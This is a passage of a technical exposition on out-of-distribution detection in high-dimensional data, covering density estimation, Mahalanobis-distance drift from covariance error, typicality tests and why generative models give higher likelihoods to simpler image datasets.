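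A wide bandwidth does harm when the data have more structure. Suppose half the ID data follow N(−3, 1) and half follow N(3, 1), in one dimension. The true density at 0 is about 2% of its value at either peak. With a bandwidth of h = 3, the estimated density has a single peak at 0, so the detector gives its most ID-like score to a point in the gap between the clusters.

*Density Estimation* calls precise estimation in high dimension hopeless and recommends settling for an approximation that finds the regions of high probability. It suggests keeping the bandwidth h fixed and estimating the smoothed density instead of the true one. The largest error then falls like √(ln n / n) in any dimension, but the bound depends on n·h^d, so with h = 0.5 each added dimension affects it as much as halving the sample. The notes also leave open how to choose h. They also suggest treating the coordinates as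 independent and multiplying d one-dimensional estimates, or modeling only selected pairs of coordinates. This avoids the exponential growth but misses any dependence the model leaves out.

A poor density estimate need not affect the share of ID points that a detector accepts. The same notes describe a method, based on an idea of Vovk's, that adds the test point to the training sample, estimates the density from all n + 1 points and ranks the test point among them by estimated density. The detector flags the point if its estimated density is among the lowest 5%. An ID test point is equally likely to have any rank, so the detector flags at most 5% of ID points, however bad the estimate. A poor estimate instead makes the detector accept more OOD points.

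### The nearest-neighbour estimate

A nearest-neighbour estimate fixes the number of points in the region and lets its size vary. If the k-th nearest of N training points is at distance r_k from z, the density estimate is

p̂(z) = (k − 1) / (N · volume of the ball of radius r_k around z).

For example, if N = 100, k = 11 and the eleventh-nearest point on a line is 0.05 away, the ball is an interval of length 0.1 and the estimate is 10/(100 × 0.1) = 1. Using k − 1 instead of k makes the estimate correct on average if the true density is constant inside the ball.

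In high dimension, the ball is too large to assume that the density is roughly constant inside it. In the cube example from Ghosal and colleagues, the neighbourhood containing ten points has an edge of 0.9958, so it averages away local variation in the density. Reducing the edge to 0.5 would take about 10,000 points in ten dimensions and more than 10⁶¹⁷ points in 2,048 dimensions.

The estimate is also extremely sensitive to r_k, because the volume of the ball grows like r_k to the power of the dimension. In 2,048 dimensions, a 1% increase in r_k reduces the estimate by a factor of about 700 million. This doesn't affect detection, because for fixed k and N the estimate always falls as r_k rises. A detector can use r_k instead of the estimate and get exactly the same AUROC.

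### What Theorem 4.1 says about detection

Ghosal and colleagues base a second argument against high dimension on this estimate. They write m for the feature dimension, and their ID and OOD regions are those where p_in is at least λ and below λ. Δ(m) is the average true density in the ID region minus the average in the OOD region, and Δ̂(m) is the same difference for the estimated density. Their Theorem 4.1 gives the bound

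Δ̂(m) ≥ Δ(m) − O( (k/N)^(1/m) + k^(−1/2) ).

The proof takes the average error of the nearest-neighbour estimate from earlier work by Zhao and Lai and subtracts it from the true gap. It also divides that error by the ID probability of the smaller region, which is 5% at the usual threshold, and absorbs the resulting factor of 20 into the O(·).

When m is large, adding training points barely shrinks the error term, (k/N)^(1/m). With k = 20 and N = 50,000, it is 0.0004 for m = 1, 0.46 for m = 10, 0.92 for m = 100 and 0.996 for m = 2,048. Halving it at m = 100 would take 2^100 (about 10^30) times as many training points.

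But the theorem gives only a lower bound on the gap. A larger error term weakens this bound even if the gap itself stays the same or grows. For example, if every coordinate shifts by 0.3, nearest-neighbour distances separate the groups better as dimension grows, even though (k/N)^(1/m) keeps rising.

The gap is also hard to compare between dimensions because density is probability per unit of volume, and the unit changes with m. Halving every coordinate multiplies all densities, and therefore the gap, by 2^m without changing how points rank by density. The true gap can't be larger than the highest density, which for a standard normal distribution is 0.4 in one dimension, 0.0001 in ten and about 10^(−40) in a hundred. Ghosal and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a gap that stays nearly constant as m grows, but for the normal distribution the gap shrinks to practically nothing while the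 subtracted term approaches a constant. The bound is then negative, and so gives no guarantee, unless the hidden constants shrink just as fast.

Another problem is that the proof weights points in both regions by the ID density, so its average over the OOD region describes rare ID points rather than points from a different distribution.

The theorem therefore explains little about the paper's detector, which uses about 85 of 342 features to predict each class. Going from 342 dimensions to 85 would reduce (k/N)^(1/m) only from 0.98 to 0.91. And at test time the detector still computes distances from the full normalised feature vector, so m remains 342. If the method improves detection on images, the more likely reason is that training changes the features. The theorem also doesn't account for the possibility that features with m coordinates vary in far fewer than m directions, which can make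 estimation much easier.

### How unseen ID points drift outward from a fitted Gaussian

A Gaussian fit replaces the exponential requirement with a much milder one. The builder estimates a mean x̄ and a covariance matrix S from n training points and scores a new point by its squared Mahalanobis distance,

D² = (x − x̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − x̄).

Linear changes of coordinates don't affect this distance, so we can assume that the true ID distribution is N(0, I_d).

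The average of D² over the training points is exactly d. S is the average of (x_i − x̄)(x_i − x̄)ᵀ over those points, so the average of D² is the trace of S⁻¹S, which is the d × d identity matrix.

For a new ID point, x − x̄ has covariance (1 + 1/n)·I_d and is independent of S. The mean of D² is therefore 1 + 1/n times the mean trace of S⁻¹. For Gaussian data, the distribution of S is a scaled Wishart distribution, and the mean of S⁻¹ is n/(n − d − 2) times the identity. This gives

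mean of D² = d·(n + 1)/(n − d − 2) ≈ d·n/(n − d − 2),

provided that n is greater than d + 2.

The distance increases because S underestimates the variance in some directions and overestimates it in others. With d = 2,000 and n = 5,000, its estimated variances range from about 0.14 to 2.7, although every true variance is 1. Dividing by 0.14 increases the distance more than dividing by 2.7 reduces it. The training points' distances don't increase in the same way because S was fitted to those points.

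At d = 2,000, a typical training point lies at distance 44.7 from the mean. A typical unseen ID point lies at 57.8 if n = 5,000 and at 47.1 if n = 20,000. With n = 5,000, a detector whose threshold is the 95th percentile of the training distances, about 45.6, will reject practically every new ID point.

Held-out ID data fix that problem, because the builder can set the threshold from points that have drifted too. What remains is a loss of ranking quality. Suppose OOD points have a fixed shift of length r. Estimation multiplies the gap in D² by about 1/(1 − d/n), but multiplies its standard deviation by 1/(1 − d/n)^(3/2). For large n and d, this gives

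AUROC ≈ Φ( √(1 − d/n) · r² / √(4d + 4r²) ).

The only change from the known-parameter formula is the factor √(1 − d/n). The table shows the results for d = 2,000 and r = 8.

| Training points | Typical distance, unseen ID | Typical distance, OOD | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 100.2 | 101.8 | 0.62 |
| 5,000 | 57.8 | 58.7 | 0.71 |
| 20,000 | 47.1 | 47.9 | 0.75 |
| Exact parameters | 44.7 | 45.4 | 0.76 |

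With 5,000 points, the distances of unseen ID points drift by about 14 times the gap between ID and OOD, but this lowers AUROC by only 0.05 compared with using the exact parameters. Most of the difficulty at this dimension comes from the density score, which includes the noise in all 2,000 coordinates. Estimation becomes the main problem only when the number of points n is close to the dimension d.

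### The simulations of Maciejewski and colleagues

Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, simulate this by drawing n training points and n test points from N(0, I_d), fitting a Gaussian to the training points and comparing the Mahalanobis distances of the two groups. With n fixed at 5,000, the test points lie further and further out as d grows. A robust covariance estimator, designed to resist outliers in the training data, makes this worse, even when n is more than 5d.

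They chose d = 2,000 to match the last layer of the image network ResNet-101. At this size, they conclude that a detector can recognise OOD points only beyond a Mahalanobis distance of 62 if n = 5,000, or 50 if n = 20,000. These cutoffs are strict, as both lie more than 3.5 standard deviations above the typical distance of an unseen ID point. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID points would be about 59.7 for n = 5,000 and 48.4 for n = 20,000.

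The cutoffs also overstate the value of extra data, because the distances themselves are inflated. OOD points need a shift of about 17.4 to lie at an average distance of 62 with n = 5,000, and a shift of 15.8 to lie at 50 with n = 20,000. An equally strict cutoff with exact parameters would still require a shift of about 15.4.

The next experiment adds OOD points shifted by a length r in three ways. The shift is along one axis in ood1, along half the axes in ood2, and along all d axes in ood3, where each coordinate shifts by r/√d. When the features are uncorrelated, all three give practically the same result, because rotating the axes turns one shift into another without changing the ID distribution or the Mahalanobis distance.

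For r = 8 and n = 5,000, Maciejewski and colleagues conclude that the distance cannot distinguish ID test points from OOD points. They measure separation with Δ, the difference between two groups' mean distances divided by its standard error. Between ood1 and the ID test points, Δ increases from 39 for n = 5,000 to 154 for n = 50,000. They interpret this increase as better separation due to a more stable model.

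However, Δ is the statistic of Welch's t-test, so it grows with the number of test points even if the distributions stay the same. Here the test set grows along with the training set. Ten times as many test points multiply Δ by about 3.2, which accounts for most of the increase from 39 to 154. Dividing Δ by √n removes this effect and leaves 0.55 and 0.69, which correspond to AUROCs of about 0.71 and 0.75. Both values agree with the formula above. An AUROC of 0.71 is poor but better than chance, and even the exact density would reach only 0.76.

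At r = 32 the OOD points are much further out than the ID test points, and errors in the fit no longer matter. This supports the paper's claim that covariance error hurts most on near-OOD data.

Maciejewski and colleagues also test ID data in which 1,000 of the 2,000 features have a correlation of 0.5, while the OOD features remain uncorrelated. With r = 8 and n = 20,000, Δ between ood1 and the ID test points rises from 95 to 1,278. Most of this improvement comes from the difference in covariance, as the shift is no larger than before. The correlated ID features have a variance of only 0.5 in 999 directions, where OOD points have a variance of 1. This adds about 1,000 to an OOD point's squared distance, compared with 64 for the original shift.

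The direction of the shift also matters now. Δ between ood1 and ood2 is 122, even though both shifts have the same length. The inverse covariance roughly doubles the squared length of a shift along one correlated axis. It almost cancels a shift spread evenly over all the correlated features, because ID data vary widely in that direction.

### Mahalanobis distance against Local Outlier Factor

Local Outlier Factor (LOF) does not use a covariance matrix. The reachability distance from a point to one of its k nearest neighbours is the distance between the two or the distance from that neighbour to its own k-th nearest neighbour, whichever is larger. The point's local reachability density is the inverse of its average reachability distance to those k neighbours. LOF is the neighbours' average local reachability density divided by the point's own. It is close to 1 when the point's density is similar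 to its neighbours', and about 2 when the point is twice as far from its neighbours as they are from theirs.

Maciejewski and colleagues compare LOF with a Mahalanobis detector on two ID clusters and one OOD cluster, which lies at distance 8 from the nearer ID cluster. All features are uncorrelated with variance 1, and the Mahalanobis detector uses one covariance matrix for both ID clusters. At d = 2,000 with 1,000 training points per cluster, the AUROC is about 0.50 for the Mahalanobis detector and over 0.80 for LOF. With 10,000 points per cluster, the Mahalanobis detector performs almost as well as LOF, whose results hardly change with sample size.

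In the smaller sample, subtracting two cluster means from 2,000 points leaves residuals that span at most 1,998 dimensions, so a 2,000-dimensional covariance matrix fitted to them has no inverse. The detector must have used a substitute for the inverse, and the paper doesn't specify which one. The AUROC formula predicts the observed chance performance as n approaches d, since √(1 − d/n) goes to zero. The experiment shows how the method breaks down at that limit, but it is weak evidence about how Mahalanobis distance performs with an adequate sample.

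The distance between the ID clusters is also unclear. According to the text, their means are 0 and −1 in every coordinate, which puts the clusters 44.7 apart at d = 2,000, but the caption of the results figure gives the distance as 1.

LOF's AUROC of above 0.80 is surprisingly high for the simulation as described. With a shift of 8, a density score that uses the exact parameters reaches an AUROC of 0.76. No score built only from distances to points in one spherical cluster can do better on average, because those points contain no information about the direction of the shift. Maciejewski and colleagues compute LOF with respect to the closest cluster, so its higher AUROC suggests that the simulation differed from its description in some way.

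The comparison also favours LOF because it uses Euclidean distance. That is the right choice when the features have equal variances and are uncorrelated, as they are here. Mahalanobis distance requires estimating about two million variances and covariances to get the same result. Euclidean distance to each cluster's mean would also do well. An informative test of LOF would use correlated features with unequal variances, so that ignoring the covariance would hurt performance.

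### Remedies and their costs

The simplest way to reduce covariance error is to pool the classes. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so with 2,048 features the factor √(1 − d/n) is 0.77 when each class has its own covariance matrix. One shared matrix uses all 50,000 images and raises the factor to 0.98. But pooling assumes that every class has the same spread and correlations, so if one class is much more varied than the rest, its members will look unusual.

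A diagonal covariance matrix has only d variances to estimate, and a few hundred points are enough to estimate each one fairly well. But it ignores correlations, so the detector cannot use one feature to cancel the noise in another.

Maciejewski and colleagues compare these options on the features of two image networks, a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-169 trained on CIFAR-100. The OOD sets include the other CIFAR dataset, which is near-OOD, and SVHN, which contains photos of house numbers. The table gives the AUROC values.

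| ID and OOD data | Euclidean | Diagonal | Shared covariance | Per-class covariance | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.874 | 0.863 | 0.782 | 0.859 | 0.872 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.930 | 0.866 | 0.911 | 0.893 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.733 | 0.698 | 0.657 | 0.694 | 0.734 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.752 | 0.859 | 0.818 | 0.813 | 0.835 |

The paper concludes that no method is best everywhere. Sharing the covariance across classes does worst in both near-OOD comparisons, even though it uses ten or a hundred times as many images per matrix. If estimation error were the main problem, sharing should help most. The per-class results for CIFAR-100 are hard to interpret, because 500 images per class are too few to give an invertible covariance matrix for 1,664 features.

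The drift from training to test points also appears in these features. For CIFAR-10, Δ between the two groups averages about 40 with per-class covariance matrices, about 9 with a shared one, and about 9 with Euclidean distance, which uses no covariance. Some of the drift must therefore come from something other than covariance estimation, most likely that the network was trained on the training images and places them closer to their class means.

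Shrinkage compromises between a full covariance matrix and a simpler one by replacing S with (1 − α)S + αtI, where t is the average variance and α is between 0 and 1. Any positive α makes the matrix invertible and raises the smallest estimated variances, which cause most of the drift. But it also raises the estimates in directions where the true variance is small. Suppose ID data have a true variance of 0.01 in one direction and t = 1. A shift of 1 in that direction is ten standard deviations, but with α = 0.5 it counts as only about 1.4. The best α depends on where OOD data differ from ID data, which the builder doesn't know.

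A Bayesian fit makes a similar compromise through a prior distribution over covariance matrices. With the standard inverse-Wishart prior, the estimated covariance is a weighted average of a prior guess and S, and the weight on S grows with n. A hierarchical prior can also use data from other classes to improve the estimates for classes with few images, without forcing all classes to share one matrix. However, a prior centred on the wrong shape biases the distances, especially in the small classes that depend on it.

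## Why high density does not mean a typical point

In high dimension, the densest region of a distribution can have so little volume that samples practically never fall there. An OOD point in that region can therefore have a higher ID density than typical ID samples. When this happens, estimating the density more accurately does not help a detector that uses it to rank points.

### Where the samples of a Gaussian lie

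If the ID data follow N(0, I_d), the density is highest at the origin, but nearly all samples lie close to radius √d because their squared distances from the origin are d ± √(2d), as calculated earlier. At d = 1,000, the typical distance is 31.6 ± 0.7.

The log density falls by |x|²/2 from the origin to a point x, so the origin's log density exceeds the average sample's by d/2. At d = 1,000 the difference is 500, so the density at the origin is about 10^217 times higher.

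Samples rarely fall near the origin because the volume there is small enough to outweigh the higher density. At d = 1,000, a thin shell at half the typical radius, with half the thickness, has a density about 10^163 times higher than a shell at the typical radius, but its volume is smaller by a factor of 2^1000, or about 10^301. Probability is density times volume, so a sample is about 10^138 times less likely to fall in the inner shell.

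Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* with a Gaussian centred on an image in which every pixel is mid-grey. That image has the highest density, but samples from the distribution never resemble it. A density score would still rate it as the most ID-like image possible.

### A separable pair that the density score reverses

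Like a single point at the origin, a whole OOD distribution can lie where the ID density is higher than at typical ID points. If the OOD data follow N(0, 0.81·I_d), each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.9 instead of 1. Their squared distance from the origin then averages 0.81d instead of d, which puts them in a slightly smaller shell where the ID density is higher.

| d | Squared distance, ID | Squared distance, OOD | AUROC of density score | AUROC of likelihood ratio |
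|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 ± 1.4 | 0.81 ± 1.1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 10 ± 4.5 | 8.1 ± 3.6 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 100 ± 14 | 81 ± 11 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 ± 45 | 810 ± 36 | 0.0004 | 0.9996 |

At d = 1,000, the average OOD point has a log density 95 higher than the average ID point, and ID log densities have a standard deviation of only 22. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID points also accepts practically every OOD point.

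An AUROC this far below 0.5 means that the density score contains nearly all the information needed to separate the groups, but with its sign reversed. The likelihood ratio also depends only on distance from the origin, but it flags points that are too close as OOD. It catches about 99.9% of OOD points while accepting 95% of ID points. Extra dimensions make the groups in this example easier to separate but make the density score worse, whereas in the fixed-shift example they made the difference harder to detect with the density score.

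Reversing the score does not always help. If the OOD standard deviation were 1.1 instead of 0.9, the ordinary density score would have an AUROC of 0.999 and the reversed score would have an AUROC close to zero. Someone building a detector doesn't know which case applies.

### House numbers that outscore the training images

In the early 1990s, Bishop proposed flagging low-density inputs to neural networks. By the late 2010s, deep generative models could estimate densities for photographs, and Nalisnick et al. tested the idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019). They found that models trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher densities to SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, than to CIFAR-10 itself. Researchers in this field usually call the density that a model gives an input its likelihood.

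The same thing happened with models trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, when the OOD images were MNIST's handwritten digits. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, point out that the reversal occurs in only one direction. The simpler dataset gets the higher likelihood whichever one the model was trained on, so a model trained on house numbers correctly gives CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than house numbers.

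Samples from the CIFAR-10 model never looked like house numbers. An all-black image had the highest density of any input tested on a FashionMNIST model, but that model never generated one. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore suspected that the densest images lay outside the typical set.

### The typicality test

The typical set has a formal definition based on entropy, which for a continuous distribution is the average of −log p(x) over its own samples:

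H = E[−log p(x)].

A point x is typical if −log p(x) is within some tolerance ε of the entropy H. For N(0, I_d), this means ½·| |x|² − d | ≤ ε, a shell around radius √d. The origin is included only if ε is at least d/2.

The test of Nalisnick and colleagues applies this definition to a batch of M inputs that are assumed to come from the same source. It computes

ε̂ = | (1/M) · Σ −log p(x_m) − H |

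and flags the batch if ε̂ is too large. Both unusually low and unusually high densities now count as evidence of OOD data. The entropy of a deep model has no formula, so they replace H with the average of −log p over the training images. To set the threshold, they draw many batches of size M from held-out ID images and take the value that 99% of those batches stay below.

With M = 1, the test is applied to single points. For the pair in the table at d = 1,000, its AUROC is about 0.999, because the negative log-likelihood differs from H by about 95 for OOD points and typically by about 22 for ID points.

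Averaging the log density over a batch of M points shrinks the standard deviation of the random variation like 1/√M. For the fixed shift of length 10 in 10,000 dimensions, the density score had an AUROC of 0.69 on single points, but averaging over batches of 25 would raise it to about 0.99. This only works when the inputs arrive in groups from one source, so a detector that must judge one photograph at a time can't use it.

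Nalisnick and colleagues tested mostly with Glow, an invertible network that maps images to vectors and is trained so that the vectors follow a Gaussian. The density Glow assigns to an image is the Gaussian density of its vector times how much the network stretches volume around that image. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN pairs and every SVHN batch of ten, compared with about 1% of ID batches. With ImageNet as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, it flagged 2% of OOD pairs, 20% of batches of ten and 74% of batches of 25.

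The test failed on some pairs of datasets at any practical batch size. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD, it flagged only about 20% of batches even at M = 150. Both datasets come from the same pool of small photographs and so have similar low-level statistics. This is a likelier explanation than the one Nalisnick and colleagues give, that CIFAR-10 is a subset of CIFAR-100, because the two have different classes. For Glow trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the likelihoods of faces and of CIFAR images peaked at nearly the same value. The average likelihood of the whole set of CIFAR images was even closer to the training average than that of held-out faces.

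Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, tried a single-image typicality test that measures how far an image's likelihood lies from the ID median. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the test raised the AUROC from 0.16 to 0.69 when SVHN was OOD, but lowered it from 0.88 to 0.77 when CelebA was OOD. CelebA's faces mostly have low likelihoods under that model, so the one-sided score, which flags only low likelihoods, already separated them fairly well.

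They also note that single points are guaranteed to have nearly the same log density only for certain families of distributions, and nobody has shown that natural images belong to one. Suppose, for example, that half the ID data follow N(0, I_d) and half follow N(0, 0.81·I_d), with d = 1,000. The values of −log p then form two clusters about 105 apart, and H falls midway between them, more than two standard deviations from either cluster's mean. The typicality test would therefore give its best score to a point that resembles neither half.

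### OOD data inside the typical set

The test uses only the log density of each input, so it cannot detect OOD data whose log densities match those of ID data. Wang and colleagues construct an example for ID data from N(0, I_d). The first two coordinates of an OOD point lie on a circle of radius √2, and every later coordinate repeats the one two places before it. If d is even, the point's squared length is exactly d, so every OOD point has ε̂ = 0 and looks more typical than any ID point. Yet the OOD data lie in a plane that ID samples never hit, so someone who knew both distributions could separate them without error.

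Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Detection with Divergence Guarantee in Deep Generative Models*, did something similar with images. They trained Glow on FashionMNIST with a 768-dimensional Gaussian, and took the vector z that the network computes from an OOD image. They then changed its length but not its direction:

z′ = √768 · z/|z|.

The new vector z′ lies exactly at the typical radius, so it gets the best possible score on a test of its length. Running the network backwards to turn z′ into an image produced something that looked much like the original. An image can therefore be moved into the typical set of the Gaussian without becoming an image of clothing. The evidence for the resemblance is visual, but the examples are enough to show that typical vectors do not always decode to ID images.

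This experiment defeats a test that uses only the vector, but the test of Nalisnick and colleagues uses the full image density, which includes the stretching factor. Zhang, Liu and colleagues defeated that test by adjusting the contrast of the OOD images. Doubling the contrast of SVHN made its likelihoods coincide with those of CIFAR-10, and the AUROC of the typicality test on batches of five fell from 0.986 to 0.335. With batches of ten it fell to 0.272, so larger batches made the test more consistently wrong.

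They attribute both failures to direction. Samples from a standard Gaussian have independent coordinates, but the vectors of OOD images have correlated coordinates, which concentrates them in particular directions. A random sample is very unlikely to point in one of those directions, whatever its length, which would explain why the model never generates such images.

Their own detector looks for these correlations. It fits a Gaussian with mean μ̃ and covariance Σ̃ to the vectors of a batch and measures how far this fit is from N(0, I_n) by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

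½ · ( −ln|Σ̃| + tr Σ̃ + μ̃ᵀμ̃ − n ).

The method cuts each 768-dimensional vector into 48 pieces of 16 coordinates and treats the pieces as separate samples so that it can work with small batches. Its AUROC on batches of five was 0.976 for ordinary SVHN and 1.00 for the high-contrast version. CIFAR-100 remained difficult, with an AUROC of only about 0.70 even on batches of 200.

### Rival explanations of the reversal

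Typicality is one explanation of the high likelihoods that models give to simpler images. Others appeal to the entropy of the OOD data, to the complexity of individual images or to the models' built-in preferences. (A further proposal, based on local intrinsic dimension, belongs with the geometry of low-dimensional surfaces.)

Wang and colleagues tested several scores on single images, which allows a comparison of some of these ideas. The table gives AUROC values for models that predict each pixel from the ones before it. The white-noise test in the last column ignores the density and checks whether the model's prediction errors for an image are uncorrelated, as they should be for ID data.

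| ID and OOD data | Likelihood | Distance from median likelihood | Likelihood corrected for complexity | White-noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10, CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| CelebA, SVHN | 0.15 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| CelebA, CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet, SVHN | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| TinyImageNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.85 |

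If typicality explains the reversal, even simple models should show it, and they do. When Wang and colleagues replaced the neural network with a single Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10 pixels, the AUROC of the likelihood on SVHN was 0.02, lower than for the deep model.

In another experiment they treated a generative model as the true ID distribution, which let them compute a close bound on the true densities. They drew 80,000 images from it, trained two other models on these, and made OOD images by setting half of the original model's hidden variables to zero, their most probable value. These OOD images had higher true densities than ID images, and both trained models also gave them higher densities. The ID and OOD densities overlapped more in the less accurate of these two models. A model that gives OOD images low density is therefore not necessarily better.

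In the Gaussian example, the gap in log density grows in proportion to the dimension d, but the random variation grows only in proportion to √d, so the reversal is slight at d = 1 and almost complete at d = 1,000.

**Entropy.** Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem start from an identity that holds for any model p and any data distribution Q:

average of log p over Q = −KL(Q‖p) − H(Q).

The first term on the right measures how badly the model fits Q, and the second is the entropy of Q. OOD data with low entropy can have a high average likelihood despite a poor fit. In the Gaussian example at d = 1,000, the ID density fits the OOD data worse by 10.4, but the entropy of the OOD data is lower by 105.4. The difference of 95 is the gap in average log density given earlier.

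The identity concerns averages, but Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that the reversal also holds for most individual pairs of points if the gap is large compared with the variation in log density. In this example, their bound guarantees the reversal for at least 91% of pairs, and the true share is 99.96%.

They argue that house numbers have lower entropy than CIFAR-10, which would also explain why the reversal happens in only one direction. However, they ran no experiments, and entropy is hard to estimate in high dimension. They also concede that if the model were perfect and the two kinds of image never overlapped, KL(Q‖p) would be infinite and the OOD likelihoods would be vanishingly small. Real models don't assign such small likelihoods, so either imperfect fit must contribute to the reversal or the distributions must overlap.

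The identity holds in every dimension, but dimension matters because entropy adds up over independent coordinates. A small difference per pixel value therefore becomes a large one over 3,072 values. Entropy and typicality are less opposed than they may appear, since the same Gaussian example illustrates both and the identity accounts for the size of the gap.

**Image complexity.** Serrà and colleagues proposed a version of this idea for single images. Because simple images get high likelihoods, their method subtracts the log likelihood implied by a general-purpose compressor such as PNG. The simpler the image, the better it compresses and the lower its score for a given model likelihood. The result is a log likelihood ratio in which the compressor stands in for p_out. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem observe that the entropy of the incoming data cancels out of the ratio's average.

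The correction works very well for most pairs in the table, but poorly when TinyImageNet is the ID set. Wang and colleagues also made artificial ID images by blending two object classes, and used unblended images of those classes as OOD. In one test the OOD images were slightly more complex than the ID images, contrary to the assumption, and the corrected score failed completely with a pixel-by-pixel model. Complexity is a property of the image rather than of the dimension, but the difference in likelihood it causes grows with the number of pixels.

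A model's inductive bias is its built-in tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, invertible networks such as Glow learn generic image features that also fit images unlike the training data. Schirrmeister and colleagues similarly find that low-level features dominate the likelihoods of convolutional networks.

The best evidence that the model matters comes from comparing different models on the same data. Nalisnick and colleagues used FashionMNIST as ID data and NotMNIST, a set of letters in assorted fonts, as OOD data. They flagged 99% of batches of two images using likelihoods from a variational autoencoder, but only 1% of batches using likelihoods from PixelCNN, even with 25 images per batch. The images have the same dimension in both cases, so dimension alone cannot explain the difference.

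The reversal occurs under a single Gaussian, so it doesn't require a deep network. But this doesn't rule out the low-level explanation, because a Gaussian models only the means and covariances of the pixels. Low-level differences are also enough to separate many of these datasets. A white-noise test based on the same Gaussian has an AUROC of 0.95 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. When Wang and colleagues restricted the OOD images to classes of CIFAR-100 unlike anything in CIFAR-10, every score based on the pixel-by-pixel model or the Gaussian had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.61.

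The evidence doesn't establish a single cause of the reversal. Typicality and entropy explain how an exact density can produce it, and why the effect can be so large in high dimension. Which datasets show the reversal also depends on what a particular model has learned.

### How a change of coordinates reorders densities

All of these explanations take the coordinates for granted. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the trouble starts there. An invertible change of coordinates z = f(x) keeps all the information in a data point, but it stretches some regions and compresses others. The density changes to

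p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det J(x)|,

where J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f, and its determinant measures how much f expands volume near x. Since this factor varies from place to place, the densities can change order.

For example, let the ID data follow N(0, 1) and the OOD data N(3, 1), and record z = Φ(x) instead of x. The ID data are then uniform between 0 and 1, with density 1. The density score gives every point the same value, so its AUROC drops from 0.967 to 0.5. The typicality test also fails, because every point has exactly the average log density. But the OOD data are concentrated near z = 1, and the likelihood ratio still has an AUROC of 0.983. The factor |det J| appears in both p_in and p_out, so it cancels in their ratio, and optimal separability is the same in all coordinates.

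Le Lan and Dinh show that such a map to uniform density exists in any number of dimensions for strictly positive densities on convex regions. They also prove that a change of coordinates can produce any ranking of points by density. For any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, there are coordinates in which the density at every point equals s(x). Stretching the last coordinate by a factor of p_X(x)/s(x) at each point gives these coordinates.

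Requiring the data to follow a familiar distribution does not help either. In two or more dimensions, for any two points, there is a change of coordinates that swaps their densities but leaves the overall distribution unchanged. It rotates a small region containing both points and changes nothing outside that region. A network can therefore map ID images to a perfect standard Gaussian and still place a particular ordinary image where an outlier should be.

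Such maps are contrived, and Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely design inputs to mislead a detector. But ordinary recording choices have similar effects. In their example, each pixel has three colour values. Dark pixels are spread evenly over a cube of colours with sides of length 10, and white pixels over a cube with sides of length 1. If one pixel in 1,001 is white, both kinds have the same density, because white pixels are a thousand times rarer but occupy a thousandth of the volume. (The paper prints the share of white pixels as 1001⁻³, but equal densities require 1/1001.) A density score would therefore not mark a few white pixels in a black picture as unusual.

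The argument works in any dimension, so it is not a form of the curse of dimensionality. But the choice of coordinates matters more in high dimension, because log |det J| adds up contributions from every coordinate. Suppose a camera stores the logarithm of each brightness value instead of the value itself. The log density of an image then changes by the sum of its log brightnesses. If two images have 3,072 values each and one is 10% brighter throughout, the difference between their log densities shifts by 293.

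Le Lan and Dinh conclude that an anomaly detector needs explicit assumptions about the anomalies. They favour density ratios, which are unaffected by the choice of coordinates but require a guess at p_out. Their result shows that an accurate density is not a sufficient reason to expect density scores to succeed, but it doesn't show that they must fail on real data.

### When OOD data are uniform

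*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) defends the density score on the grounds that it is optimal when the OOD data are uniform over the region where ID data can occur. The OOD density p_out is then constant in that region, so the density score ranks points exactly as the likelihood ratio does, and no other score has a higher AUROC.

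A uniform OOD distribution is sufficient for the density score to be optimal, but not necessary. The score is optimal whenever the likelihood ratio rises with p_in, as it does for a Gaussian OOD distribution with the same centre as the ID data and a wider spread. In the example with the narrower OOD Gaussian, the ratio also depends only on p_in, but it falls as p_in rises, which is why the density score has an AUROC near zero.

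The result doesn't contradict Le Lan and Dinh, because whether data are uniform depends on the coordinates. OOD data that are uniform in x are generally not uniform in z = f(x). In pixel coordinates, uniform OOD data would be static, with every pixel value drawn independently, unlike photographs of house numbers. Järve and colleagues suspect that some change of coordinates always makes the OOD data uniform, but leave the proof to future work. Le Lan and Dinh's map does this for any strictly positive p_out on a convex region, but constructing it requires knowing p_out. Calling the OOD data uniform in a given set of coordinates is therefore an assumption about where they lie.

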